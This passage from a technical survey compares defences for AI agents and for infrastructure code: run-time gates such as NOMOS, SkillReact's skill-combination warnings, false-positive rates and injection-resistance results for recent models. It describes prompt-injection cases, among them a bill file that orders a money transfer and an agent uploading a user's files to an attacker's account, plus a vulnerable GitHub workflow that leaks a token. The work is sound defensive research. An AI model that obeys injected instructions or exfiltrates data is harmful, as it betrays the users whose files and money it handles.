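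Monitoring the agent at run time did not always give better results. Falco, an open-source program that applies rules to operating-system calls, flagged every session, including harmless ones. Its default rules treat starting a shell or writing a hidden temporary file as suspicious, and Claude Code does both in normal work. A classifier that the researchers trained on their own sessions caught 92.2% of the 731 attacks, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. However, its training data included the same kinds of attack, and it judged each session only after the session ended.

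### Treating the unknown as unsafe

A scanner can avoid some misses by assuming the worst wherever it lacks information. This is stricter than reporting UNKNOWN, as ACaM does. If K contains the labels that the scanner has confirmed and M those that it can't rule out, the rule flags an agent when

F ⊆ K ∪ M

As long as every real label is in K or M, an incomplete label can't hide a forbidden combination.

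Giving all three labels to a server with unreadable code would produce more warnings, because the server would violate the trifecta rule by itself. If a scanner treated every server without available source this way, about 7,300 of the 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census would violate the rule.

Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off in OpenClaw's code. Many of their rules flag a risky operation unless a recognised safety check surrounds it. Adding the rules to CodeQL, a widely used code analyser, raised the share of 217 known flaws it detected from 13.8% to 75.1%. That count is generous, because any finding in a file that the fix later changed counted as a success. The researchers then reviewed 50 findings in OpenClaw's current code, half from CodeQL and half from a matching set of Semgrep rules, and found that only six were real flaws.

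Assuming the worst also works only for gaps that the scanner can detect. The scanner can mark a remote server as unknown, but not a chat window missing from its inventory or a tool that the server adds later.

### What is left to run time

Runtime controls can enforce some of the six assumptions. For example, if the host refuses tools that have changed since approval, it enforces the assumption that the tool list stays the same.

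| Assumption | Run-time control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tools stay the same | The host refuses changed definitions | A tool behaves differently under the same definition |
| Tools do only what their labels say | A sandbox limits files and processes | The agent misuses a permitted file, or a process escapes |
| Data leaves only by known channels | A network allowlist covers the tools and the chat window | An attacker can collect data from a permitted site |
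| Stored text is harmless | Data-flow tracking keeps it marked as untrusted | The mark gets lost, or legitimate uses fail |
| Permissions stay the same | A gate checks every tool call against fixed rules | The rules permit a harmful call |
| The agent program obeys its settings | The operating system enforces the limits | The limits are too broad for the task |

A site on a network allowlist may accept data from anyone, as in the Antigravity attack. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default contact only approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's API. Willison describes how the security company PromptArmor exploited this in January 2026. The injected text included the attacker's API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

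A run-time control can check only the actions that reach it. Toyoda and colleagues compared eight arrangements of these controls against their 15 paths. A gateway in front of remote tool servers can examine a call's arguments, but the agent may start a local server that bypasses the gateway. Five of the paths bypass every arrangement except one that works in the operating system's kernel. A kernel control covers nearly everything, but it doesn't record the content of messages. The researchers tested only four of the paths and derived the other results by analysis.

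Wrong tool labels can weaken a gate as well as a scanner. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a program for running agents under fixed policies, acknowledges that such a program can reject unknown tools but can't fully determine what every external capability will do.

### NOMOS: rules checked before use

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) combines advance checking with a run-time gate. The system turns a written policy into rules, tests whether the rules can work, and then applies them to each tool call.

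A language model reads the policy and proposes rules. Each rule has a condition from a fixed list and a set of tools that it guards. In one test, a shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model proposed a rule that blocked every tool until then, including the two that look up the customer's identity, so no customer could ever have got past it. NOMOS finds this deadlock without a model. If G is the set of tools that a rule guards and E the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, the corrected rule guards

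G \ E

The lookup tools then stay available. NOMOS also rejects rules that depend on an argument the tool doesn't have, or on a condition that no tool can satisfy. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a test with an airline's policy, eight of the 14 resulting rules couldn't work. A rule can pass the checks and still have the wrong meaning, and two rules that each pass can still block each other.

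At run time, the gate bases its decisions only on the user's messages and specific fields in tool results. It ignores the agent's claims, so an attacker gains nothing by getting the model to say that the user approved a payment. In one attack, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contained an instruction to send money to another account. The agent tried to send the money, but the gate blocked the transfer because the user had not named that account and it was not in the transaction history.

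Yu and colleagues tested the gate on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with Gemma 4 26B as the agent:

| Tasks | Attack success without → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed without → with gate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% | 5.0 |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | 8.3 |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% | 22.5 |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% | 76.2 |

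The losses in travel and banking could be due to chance, but the other two are too large to be. The gate works well when users name the people and places that the agent should act on. In Slack, the agent often has to find them by reading. For example, a user may ask it to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team. The agent then opens a link that the user never named, as it also does in an attack.

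Part of the loss in Slack came from fixing a condition that checked only the `recipient` argument. It let through every call to a tool without that argument, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. The repaired rule also checks other kinds of target and blocks any that the user didn't name. It stopped all 15 attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Injected text can affect the agent even where the table shows a zero. In eight of 288 banking attacks, the agent sent an unwanted payment to someone already in the transaction history, which the policy allows. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker might get into that history by sending the user money first, but they didn't test this. They wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves and knew the attacks. They have not released the software, so outsiders can't repeat the full test.

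Other run-time defences also have drawbacks. Progent, which generates rules for each task, let 5.6% of the banking attacks through in the same team's comparison and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by 16.7 points. For CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, Yu and colleagues cite losses of 3 to 32 points depending on the model. A gate can also improve an agent's work. In an airline benchmark without attackers, where forbidden booking changes often made tasks fail, the estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row rose from 27.4% to 40.6% with a gate.

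### Which protection should come first

*Agentproof* (2026) argues for static checks before deployment. When an agent follows a fixed workflow, a program can examine the whole workflow graph without running it. One of the paper's examples has a step with no way forward, which a filter on the model's text can't fix. A static check also finds a dangerous combination before an attacker does, and removing an unnecessary tool protects every later session. A gate that checks each call separately, as Cedar does, may allow every step of a leak.

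The opposing view is that only run-time enforcement counts, because a finding in a report doesn't block anything. Most agents also choose their steps as they go. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that static methods can be sound before deployment, but only for finite workflows specified in advance. It rates run-time monitors as more practical, although their guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement is enough.

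For an agent already running with all three trifecta capabilities, enforcement is more urgent than static checking. If Dana's mail server refuses every recipient except her, it closes the mail route even if no scanner has examined the agent. But someone first has to notice that data can leave through both mail and `web_fetch`. A static check can find both routes on the day Dana writes the file and confirm before each new deployment that the restrictions are still there.

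## How many warnings are false

A check that runs before every deployment repeats its false positives each time. The number of false positives depends on the definition of "false", and published rates are based on at least three different ones.

### Three reasons to reject a finding

Suppose a scanner reports that an agent has all three trifecta labels. The agent's owner might reject the finding for one of these reasons:

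- Wrong label: a tool lacks a capability that the scanner gave it. For example, the scanner labelled a calculator as an outbound channel.
- No working attack: every label is right, but nobody can use the combination to do harm. For example, the stranger's text and the private data never reach the same context.
- Accepted risk: an attack works, but the owner thinks the agent is worth the risk. Dana's company would be making this choice if it gave the office assistant an exception until March.

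Each reason has a different remedy. Better labelling removes the warning about the calculator, and a permission graph can remove the warning about separate contexts. An accepted risk needs a recorded exception, because the finding is true and the owner may later change their mind.

Let N be the number of findings. Let W, X and A be the numbers that the owner rejects because of a wrong label, because no attack works, and because the risk is acceptable. Precision then has three possible values:

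label precision = (N − W) / N

attack precision = (N − W − X) / N

action precision = (N − W − X − A) / N

For example, if we invent the numbers N = 100, W = 15, X = 45 and A = 20, the same scanner has a precision of 85%, 40% or 20%, depending on how precision is defined.

The rates in earlier sections mix these measures:

| Measurement | Share judged right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|
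| MCP-SEC's labels | 85.5% | Reviewers agreed with the label |
| AgentFlow's findings | 73% | Reviewers confirmed the risk in the code |
| KnotScryer's chains | 79.2% | An attack worked |
| Shevrin and Margalit's cloud paths | About half | The path needed fixing |

KnotScryer and AgentFlow look about equally precise here, but only KnotScryer's developers tested their tool's findings with attacks. The cloud paths have the lowest figure even though all of them were technically correct.

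An attack can also succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Someone who tried one of the weaker tool chains, out of the ten from Zhao and colleagues, only once would probably have seen it fail and called the warning false.

### SkillReact's flagged pairs

*When Safe Skills Collide* (May 2026) is one of the few studies that count combination warnings across a registry and then estimate how many are real. The researchers tried to download all 5,128 skills their crawler found on ClawHub and obtained 1,520. When they later retried 286 of the failed downloads, 269 of those skills were available, so faults in their own software probably caused most of these failures. They don't know whether the missing skills resemble the ones they analysed.

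SkillReact searches a skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, receiving network connections, reading environment variables, starting processes, using credentials and reading system information. Each of its ten forbidden patterns combines two or three of these. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a pattern on their own. The other 651 were safe alone by this standard, and they form

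651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs

SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%. One pair can match several patterns, so the flagged pairs produced 78,878 pattern hits. The last column below shows how many of 20 sampled hits a reviewer judged to be real risks.

| Pattern | Capabilities | Severity | Flagged pairs | Real, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, send data | High | 33,708 | 2 |
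| Environment exfiltration | Read environment, send data | High | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Use credentials, send data | Critical | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Use credentials, read files, send data | Critical | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Read system information, send data | Medium | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment, start processes | High | 1,176 | 9 |
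| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start processes | High | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Send data, write files, start processes | Critical | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Use credentials, send data, start processes | Critical | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Receive connections, start processes | Critical | 56 | 1 |

SkillReact's "lethal trifecta" differs from Willison's because it doesn't require untrusted input. Neither does any other pattern in the table. SkillReact treats exposure to untrusted input as part of how an attack arrives, not as a capability of a skill. The 22.25% therefore can't be used as the share of pairs that would violate Willison's trifecta rule.

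### How the audit worked

The researchers drew 20 random hits for each pattern, 200 in total. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged each hit separately, using both skills' instructions and the passages that SkillReact had matched. One person then reviewed all 200 hits and could see both models' answers.

The reviewer chose among four verdicts. "Valid" meant that both skills had the required capabilities and the harm was plausible. "False positive" meant that at least one capability came from a misleading text match. "Benign by context" meant that the capabilities were real but no plausible workflow would lead to the harm. The fourth verdict was "unclear".

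One of these verdicts corresponds to a wrong label and another roughly to no working attack, although nobody tried to attack the sampled pairs. The paper reports only how many hits were valid, so readers can't tell how many of the other 161 had wrong labels. No hit could be classed as an accepted risk, because the skills had no owner to ask.

The reviewer judged 39 of the 200 hits valid. To estimate the share among all 78,878 hits, the researchers weighted each pattern by how often it occurs:

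estimated share = Σ (pattern's share of all hits × pattern's valid share in the sample)

An estimated 18.2% of hits are valid, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The interval is wide mainly because data exfiltration, the most common pattern, accounts for 42.7% of all hits. Only two of its 20 sampled hits were valid, and if the reviewer had accepted one more, the estimate would have risen by about two percentage points (0.427 × 0.05).

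Many of the rejected hits probably had wrong labels. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled 50 skills, and the researchers measured its agreement with SkillReact on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.50 for sending data but 0.03 for reading files, and the data exfiltration pattern requires both labels. One of the search patterns for sending data matches web addresses, so a link in the documentation can trigger that label. About 9% of the matched passages were near a negative word, as in "no API keys needed".

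The reviewer upheld the two models' verdict on all 159 hits where they agreed. The models may have been right, but the reviewer may also have been following them, which is a weakness in the audit. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend a second reviewer and a round in which the reviewer can't see the models' answers.

The paper also proposes a gate that would run SkillReact whenever a user installs a skill. The gate would block the installation if the new skill completes a critical pattern and give a warning for other patterns. It would block skills that complete the dropper pattern, although two of 20 dropper hits in the audit were valid. It would only warn about privilege escalation, where nine of 20 were valid. The severity ratings reflect how much harm an attack could do, but a team choosing what to block also needs to know how often the warning is right.

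### Ten skills chosen at random

Suppose a user installs ten of the 651 skills, chosen at random. They form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. On average, SkillReact would flag about ten of these (45 × 0.2225), and about two would be real risks (45 × 0.0405).

The 4.05% in the second calculation is the paper's estimate of the share of all pairs that are real risks. It is 22.25% multiplied by 18.2%, which assumes flagged pairs are valid as often as pattern hits are. The audit didn't measure how often flagged pairs are valid, and that rate could differ from the rate for hits because a pair with three hits counts three times among hits but only once among pairs.

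The paper's figures limit how large the error can be. At most, if every valid hit belonged to a different pair, about 14,360 pairs would be risky, or 6.8% of the total. The lower limit comes from the 17,808 environment exfiltration hits, a quarter of which appear to be valid. Each of these hits belongs to a different pair, so at least 4,452 pairs must be risky, or 2.1%. A set of ten skills would then contain between one and three risky pairs on average, before allowing for sampling error.

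The calculation also depends on some less realistic assumptions:

- The user chooses at random. In practice people install skills that suit their work, and these may have similar capabilities.
- All ten skills are safe alone. If the user chose from the full 1,520, between five and six would already match a pattern by themselves.
- The agent can use all the skills in one session, with no sandbox or confirmation prompt between them.

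Even if the averages are right, individual users could see very different results. For example, SkillReact flags nine pairs if one of the ten skills can send data and the other nine can only read files, but it flags none if all ten can only read files.

In the first case, SkillReact's gate would give only one warning because it pools the capabilities of everything installed. A second mode lists the nine pairs as evidence.

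### Whether a resistant model makes a warning false

Some owners will reject a finding because they believe their model would refuse the attack. If they're right, the warning belongs under "no working attack", and a scanner that ignores the model will produce many false positives.

To test how much the model matters, the SkillReact researchers gave three Claude models the instructions for a pair of skills that together match the dropper pattern, then asked them directly to download a script and run it. Each model had nine trials, three with each of three pairs.

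| Model | Issued both commands | Issued only the download | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The test recorded which commands the models issued, but not whether the download worked. The researchers also gave the same request to six models from other companies, without tools, and judged their written answers. Three of the six models complied fully in all nine trials, while Qwen3.7-max did so only once.

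A control experiment kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. Each of the same six models had three trials per condition. They complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 11 or 12 with a single skill, in 12 with two unrelated skills and in 11 with the flagged pair. Installing the flagged pair didn't make the models comply more often.

The warning about the pair could still be correct, because the control measured willingness and a combination rule is about ability. The six models had no tools, so the skills couldn't affect what they were able to do. In the Claude tests, the host already provided a shell, which was enough to download and run a script without either skill. The user also made the request openly, whereas a combination rule is meant to protect against instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

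The tests also show that a model's good record can be unreliable. In an earlier round, the researchers gave the models short descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills. Sonnet 4.6 attempted a forbidden action in 10 of 27 trials, while Haiku 4.5 did so in four. An owner who had seen only the later test would have thought Sonnet was the safest of the three models.

### Results for newer models

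The argument from resistance has become stronger during 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan with 1,804 injection attacks that had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software.

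Fixed collections of attacks tend to make a model look safer than it is, however, because a real attacker can change the text until it works. Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 scenarios, and in 18 when Anthropic's injection detectors were on. This attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, an advantage that few real attackers would have. Even so, the difference between 1.0% and 31 out of 40 shows how much the result depends on the test.

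In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announced an automated attacker, partly because the company's latest models had become too good for the usual tests to be informative. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the GPT-5.6 model Sol then failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of those hidden in emails, web pages and other material. These figures are shares of attempts in a test, not the probability of a breach. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor has an interest in such results.

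Anthropic points out that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.1% per attempt, one of the thousand agents would, on average, follow the email's instruction.

### A configuration outlives its model

The main reply to the argument from resistance is that a configuration usually stays in use longer than the model its owner tested. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). During the SkillReact study, Anthropic retired the Opus model that had been tested, which had issued no forbidden commands in response to nine direct requests. Its replacement, Opus 4.7, issued the download command in eight of nine trials, though under a somewhat different setup.

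A more capable model isn't always more resistant to attack. Gray Swan's automated attacker broke Claude Sonnet 5 in seven of the 40 coding scenarios and Fable 5.1 in 31. A team that switched from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1 to get better code could make its agent easier to attack without changing its tools.

The provider may even switch models during a task. When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. This happened in about half of the benchmark's coding runs. The switch made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded in the coding runs, but an owner who tested only one of the two models would have been running the other untested.

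Attacks also change. The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate for attackers against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, while Anthropic's September report gave 4.8% for the same model. The later report covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains much of the increase.

Resistance is a good reason to fix other findings first, but a poor reason to call a finding false. The scanner's claim is that no setting would stop a leak if the model followed a malicious instruction, and this remains true however rarely the model does so. An owner who relies on the model is accepting a risk and should record it as one. In the Rego exception for the office assistant, one more line would tie the decision to the model:

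```rego
e.model == input.model
```

If an exception to a warning depends on the model, the inventory has to include the model's exact version. When the team changes the version, the exception lapses and the warning returns. The inventory won't show if the provider switches to a fallback model.

### Scanners that disagree about the same skill

Most published comparisons of skill scanners measure how well they detect malicious skills rather than hazardous combinations. But the comparisons still show how much scanners and reviewers can differ over what deserves a warning.

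*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined ClawHub, which displays results from an LLM-based scanner, a static analyser and VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs. All three had a usable result for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446. The LLM-based scanner alone flagged 15,874.

To find out which scanner was right, two people with security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They decided that 69 needed a warning.

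| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-based | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| Static analysis | 74.8% | 21.7% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% |

Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%. The sample came from 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could still obtain, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry. "Needs a warning" meant that a person should look at the skill because of a specific concern, for instance about privacy or money, which is a much lower standard than "malicious". The LLM-based scanner applied a similar standard, labelling 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

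The scanners disagree partly because they examine different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied 67,453 skills from the same registry using VirusTotal, a static analyser, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by a single scanner. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub's automated review had judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that the review had judged merely suspicious.

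Koc and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, explain that a SkillSpector finding often shows how much damage a skill could do, not that anyone is abusing it. A capability label has a similar purpose. A reviewer looking for malware would count many such findings as false, while someone assembling an agent might want all of them. The study has no human verdicts to settle which findings are false, because a language model produced nearly all of the registry's judgements.

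Context can also greatly change how many skills look suspicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that three marketplaces classed 46.8%, 23% and 6% of their skills as malicious. For 2,887 cases in which a scanner had flagged a skill from a GitHub repository, the researchers checked whether the skill fitted the project's code and documentation, and how established the project was. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

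This doesn't mean that 99.5% of the warnings were wrong. Holzbauer and colleagues describe their score as a guide to trust, and a trustworthy project can be abandoned. They found seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over, which would affect 121 skills. This kind of context is even less helpful with hazardous combinations. The official GitHub server would easily have passed such a test, yet it was the only server the Invariant Labs attack needed.

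### High recall or few false positives

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, combined 13 public collections into MaliciousSkillBench, a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They tested three existing scanners and several simple text classifiers that they had trained themselves. In the hardest test, the skills came from collections that the classifiers had never seen. The results use the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless skills that a scanner flags:

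| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |

No detector combined high recall with few false positives. The classifier had seemed much better when the researchers mixed all the collections and split them at random, with a false-positive rate of 9.4%. It had apparently learned what harmless skills look like in particular collections and classified unfamiliar skills as malicious.

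The scanners might have done better with other settings. Wang and colleagues gave them only each skill's main instruction text, switched off SkillSpector's language model and counted only Cisco's high and critical findings. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, with a threshold based on the number of alerts. It detected 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 55%, compared with 1.1% in Wang and colleagues' study. Turning on its optional analysis with a small language model raised false positives to 40 and lowered detection to 85%.

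Truong-Le and colleagues also built a detector that runs each skill in a sandbox and gives the results and static analysis findings to a language model. It caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged only five of the 60 harmless ones. The sandbox evidence brought the largest improvement, and a check that only reads files can't match that improvement.

That detector's precision was 93%, but this figure depends on a test set in which more than half of the skills were malicious. If p is the share of malicious skills, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

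precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

ClawHub's automated review classified 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious, or about 0.3%. If that share were right and the detector performed as well on ClawHub as in the test, it would flag about 175 malicious skills and 5,600 harmless ones, and its precision would fall from 93% to 3%.

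## What infrastructure-as-code and build-workflow scanners found

Agent scanners are so new that few people besides their developers have checked their findings. Scanners for server configurations have been around longer, and several research teams have evaluated the same scanners with different judges. Scanners for build workflows look for a hazard much closer to the lethal trifecta, because one workflow file can combine strangers' code, secrets and network access.

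### Servers described in files

With infrastructure as code, an engineer describes servers, networks, accounts and permissions in files, and a program such as Puppet, Ansible, Chef or Terraform sets them up. The same files can configure thousands of machines, so a mistake spreads quickly. *IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) describes a 2024 misconfiguration that deleted the entire Google Cloud subscription of UniSuper, a pension fund, and disrupted services for more than 620,000 members for over a week.

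Before anyone applies these files, scanners such as Checkov, KICS and Trivy check them against a list of rules. For Kubernetes files alone, Checkov has more than 110 rules, KICS more than 140 and Trivy more than 160, according to *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026).

A typical rule looks for secrets written directly into a file. The research scanner GLITCH reports one if a value x meets three conditions:

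x is a variable or attribute ∧ its name suggests a password, secret or user ∧ its value is fixed text

Mei and Fu found that this rule flags the following line in a Puppet file for the cloud platform OpenStack:

```puppet
$db_user = pick($ironic_hash['db_user'], 'ironic')
```

The variable's name contains "user" and `'ironic'` is fixed text, so GLITCH reports a hard-coded secret. But `ironic` is only a default database username, which Puppet uses if a separate configuration store doesn't provide another value. The scanner can't read that store, just as an agent scanner can't read the token scopes that a mail service keeps.

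Scanners also disagree about the same files. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) ran Checkov and Trivy on valid Terraform files written by language models. Of 410 files by Claude Opus 4, 56.8% passed Trivy but only 8.5% passed Checkov. Of 401 files by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 42.9% passed Trivy and 0.5% passed Checkov. A pass therefore means little unless the scanner is named, though these figures aren't error rates, since the stricter scanner may be right more often.

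### Seven security smells

Most academic studies in this field concern security smells, which are recurring patterns in code that suggest a weakness without proving that anyone can exploit it. Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019), in *The Seven Sins*, studied 1,726 scripts and identified seven such smells, including hard-coded secrets, empty passwords and web addresses without encryption. They then built SLIC, a linter for Puppet, and ran it on 15,232 scripts from 293 repositories. It reported 21,201 smells, including 1,326 hard-coded passwords.

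To find out whether developers cared about the findings, the researchers sent bug reports for 1,000 of them, chosen at random. They received 212 responses, and developers agreed to fix 148 of the findings, which is 70% of the responses but only 15% of the reports. Nobody knows whether the other developers disagreed, were too busy or had abandoned their projects. A follow-up, *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019), found another 46,600 smells in 50,323 scripts.

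SLIC's developers had reported a precision of 99%. *Leveraging Practitioners’ Feedback to Improve a Security Linter* (Reis, Abreu and colleagues, 2022) reports very different results from running SLIC on other projects. Two of the researchers first judged 502 warnings themselves. The team then opened 228 issues on the projects' GitHub pages to ask the owners about the warnings, with each issue covering about nine warnings of the same kind. Only 33 issues received a clear answer, but these covered 298 warnings.

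| Measurement of SLIC | Warnings judged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 58 | 99% |
| Two researchers, common warnings sampled more often | 250 | 64% |
| Two researchers, 36 warnings from each rule | 252 | 55% |
| Project owners | 298 | 28% |

### Why the measurements differ

The original study's 99% and the owners' 28% probably measure different things. *The Seven Sins* counts usernames as hard-coded secrets, so a judge who applies its definition will call a warning about `$username = "mariadb"` correct. An owner is more likely to ask whether the line could cause harm. Usernames made up 48% of the secrets SLIC reported, and one owner pointed out that the flagged account names were in the product's public documentation. In the terms used for agent scanners, the 99% is close to label precision, and the 28% is closer to action precision.

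Owners also know things that aren't in the file. SLIC flags every address that begins with `http://`, and owners accepted only one of 73 such warnings. Many of these addresses point to public sources, such as Debian's software mirror, where the files aren't confidential. Other practitioners considered unencrypted connections acceptable for testing on a local machine. Two owners dismissed warnings because their applications weren't in production, so those findings are accepted risks, not scanner errors.

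Reis and colleagues may also have lowered their result by the way they counted answers. They counted a reply such as "All false positives" as rejecting every warning in an issue, so the 298 verdicts are far from independent. Rahman and colleagues asked about individual findings, and 70% of the developers' responses were favourable. Both teams heard only from people who chose to reply, so the true rate among all owners could be higher or lower than either figure.

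Even trained inspectors often disagree about these smells. *Do Experts Agree About Smelly Infrastructure?* (Masoumzadeh, Saavedra and colleagues, 2025) examined the hand-labelled files that GLITCH's developers had used to test it. Three inspectors had checked each file, and for 46.3% of the smells at least one disagreed with the others, compared with 1.6% in a similar dataset of ordinary code. No single inspector caused most of the disagreements. For 46.4% of GLITCH's false positives, at least one inspector had also seen a problem on the flagged line, though not always the one GLITCH reported.

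Studies usually settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, which hides how close the vote was. *Compared to What?* (2026), a benchmark for infrastructure code written by language models, had three practising engineers score a sample without seeing each other's ratings. Their disagreements determined how far a language model was trusted as a judge.

### Changing the rules

Reis and colleagues used the owners' complaints to build a new linter, InfraSecure. It looks for secrets only where the code assigns a value, and it ignores values that can't be secrets, such as `undef` or the name of a standard system account. On the same 250 warnings, these changes removed 45 of the 91 false positives and 12 of the 159 correct findings, raising precision from 64% to 76%.

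Later versions added a list of safe domains that each team can edit and dropped words such as "todo" from the rule about suspicious comments. They also split the rule for secrets into separate rules for passwords, keys and usernames, so a team can switch off the username warnings and keep the others. In a survey of 131 practitioners, the final version had a precision of 83%.

Reis and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 28% to 83%, but both the rules and the people judging the warnings had changed. Only 14 of the 131 practitioners came from Puppet communities. The team recruited the rest through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and they were judging other people's projects. They accepted 32 of 35 warnings about unencrypted addresses, whereas owners had rejected 72 of 73 such warnings. The list of safe domains explains some of that difference, but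 probably not most of it. The rise from 76% to 83% in the practitioners' own judgments of successive versions is a fairer measure of the later changes.

Other researchers have improved the analysis. *GLITCH* (2022), by Saavedra and Ferreira, translates Ansible, Chef and Puppet files into a common format, so a single set of rules covers all three. *Detecting and Characterizing Propagation of Security Weaknesses in Puppet-based Infrastructure Management* (2022) presents TaintPup, which traces a weak value to the part of the system that uses it. This helps show which findings are urgent, because a password that protects a database matters more than one that nothing uses.

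Mei and Fu's IntelliSA keeps GLITCH's rules and adds a filter. A large language model first judged about 1,800 of GLITCH's warnings, and the researchers trained a much smaller model on its answers. The small model runs locally and removes warnings that it considers false. The results below are for 65 known smells in Puppet files:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 27.5% | 50.8% |
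| GLITCH | 41.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude 4 alone, with GLITCH's rules in the prompt | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| IntelliSA | 84.6% | 84.6% |

By these figures, the filter cut false positives from 85 to 10 but lost six correct findings. Claude did much better at judging GLITCH's warnings than at searching the files on its own. KnotScryer already divides the work similarly for agent skills. However, losing six correct findings may be acceptable for suspicious comments but too risky for an agent that can read payroll files.

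### The `pull_request_target` hazard

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for a code repository, such as testing each proposed change. A workflow file specifies which event starts the jobs, which steps they run and which secrets they receive. Each job usually runs on a fresh virtual machine with internet access.

Anyone can open a pull request on a public repository. With the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, GitHub withholds the repository's secrets from jobs that test a stranger's code. The trigger `pull_request_target` runs the job with the repository's own privileges, so that a workflow can, for example, add a label to the request. The danger arises if the job also downloads and runs the proposed code:

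```yaml
on: pull_request_target
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
        with:
          ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
      - run: npm install && npm test
        env:
          PUBLISH_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.PUBLISH_TOKEN }}
```

The `ref` line selects the stranger's version of the code. `npm install` can then run a script from that version, which can read the publishing token and send it to any website. Removing the `ref` line or using the ordinary trigger would reduce the danger, because the job would then run either the repository's own code or the stranger's code without the token. In August 2024, attackers stole privileged credentials from Microsoft's Azure Karpenter Provider project through a workflow that checked out code from an outsider's copy of the repository.

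Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared nine scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. Four of the scanners check for dangerous uses of privileged triggers, but their rules differ:

| Scanner | What it flags | Findings | Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | A privileged trigger, whatever the job does next | 196 | 184 |
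| poutine | A privileged trigger with a risky later step | 201 | 112 |
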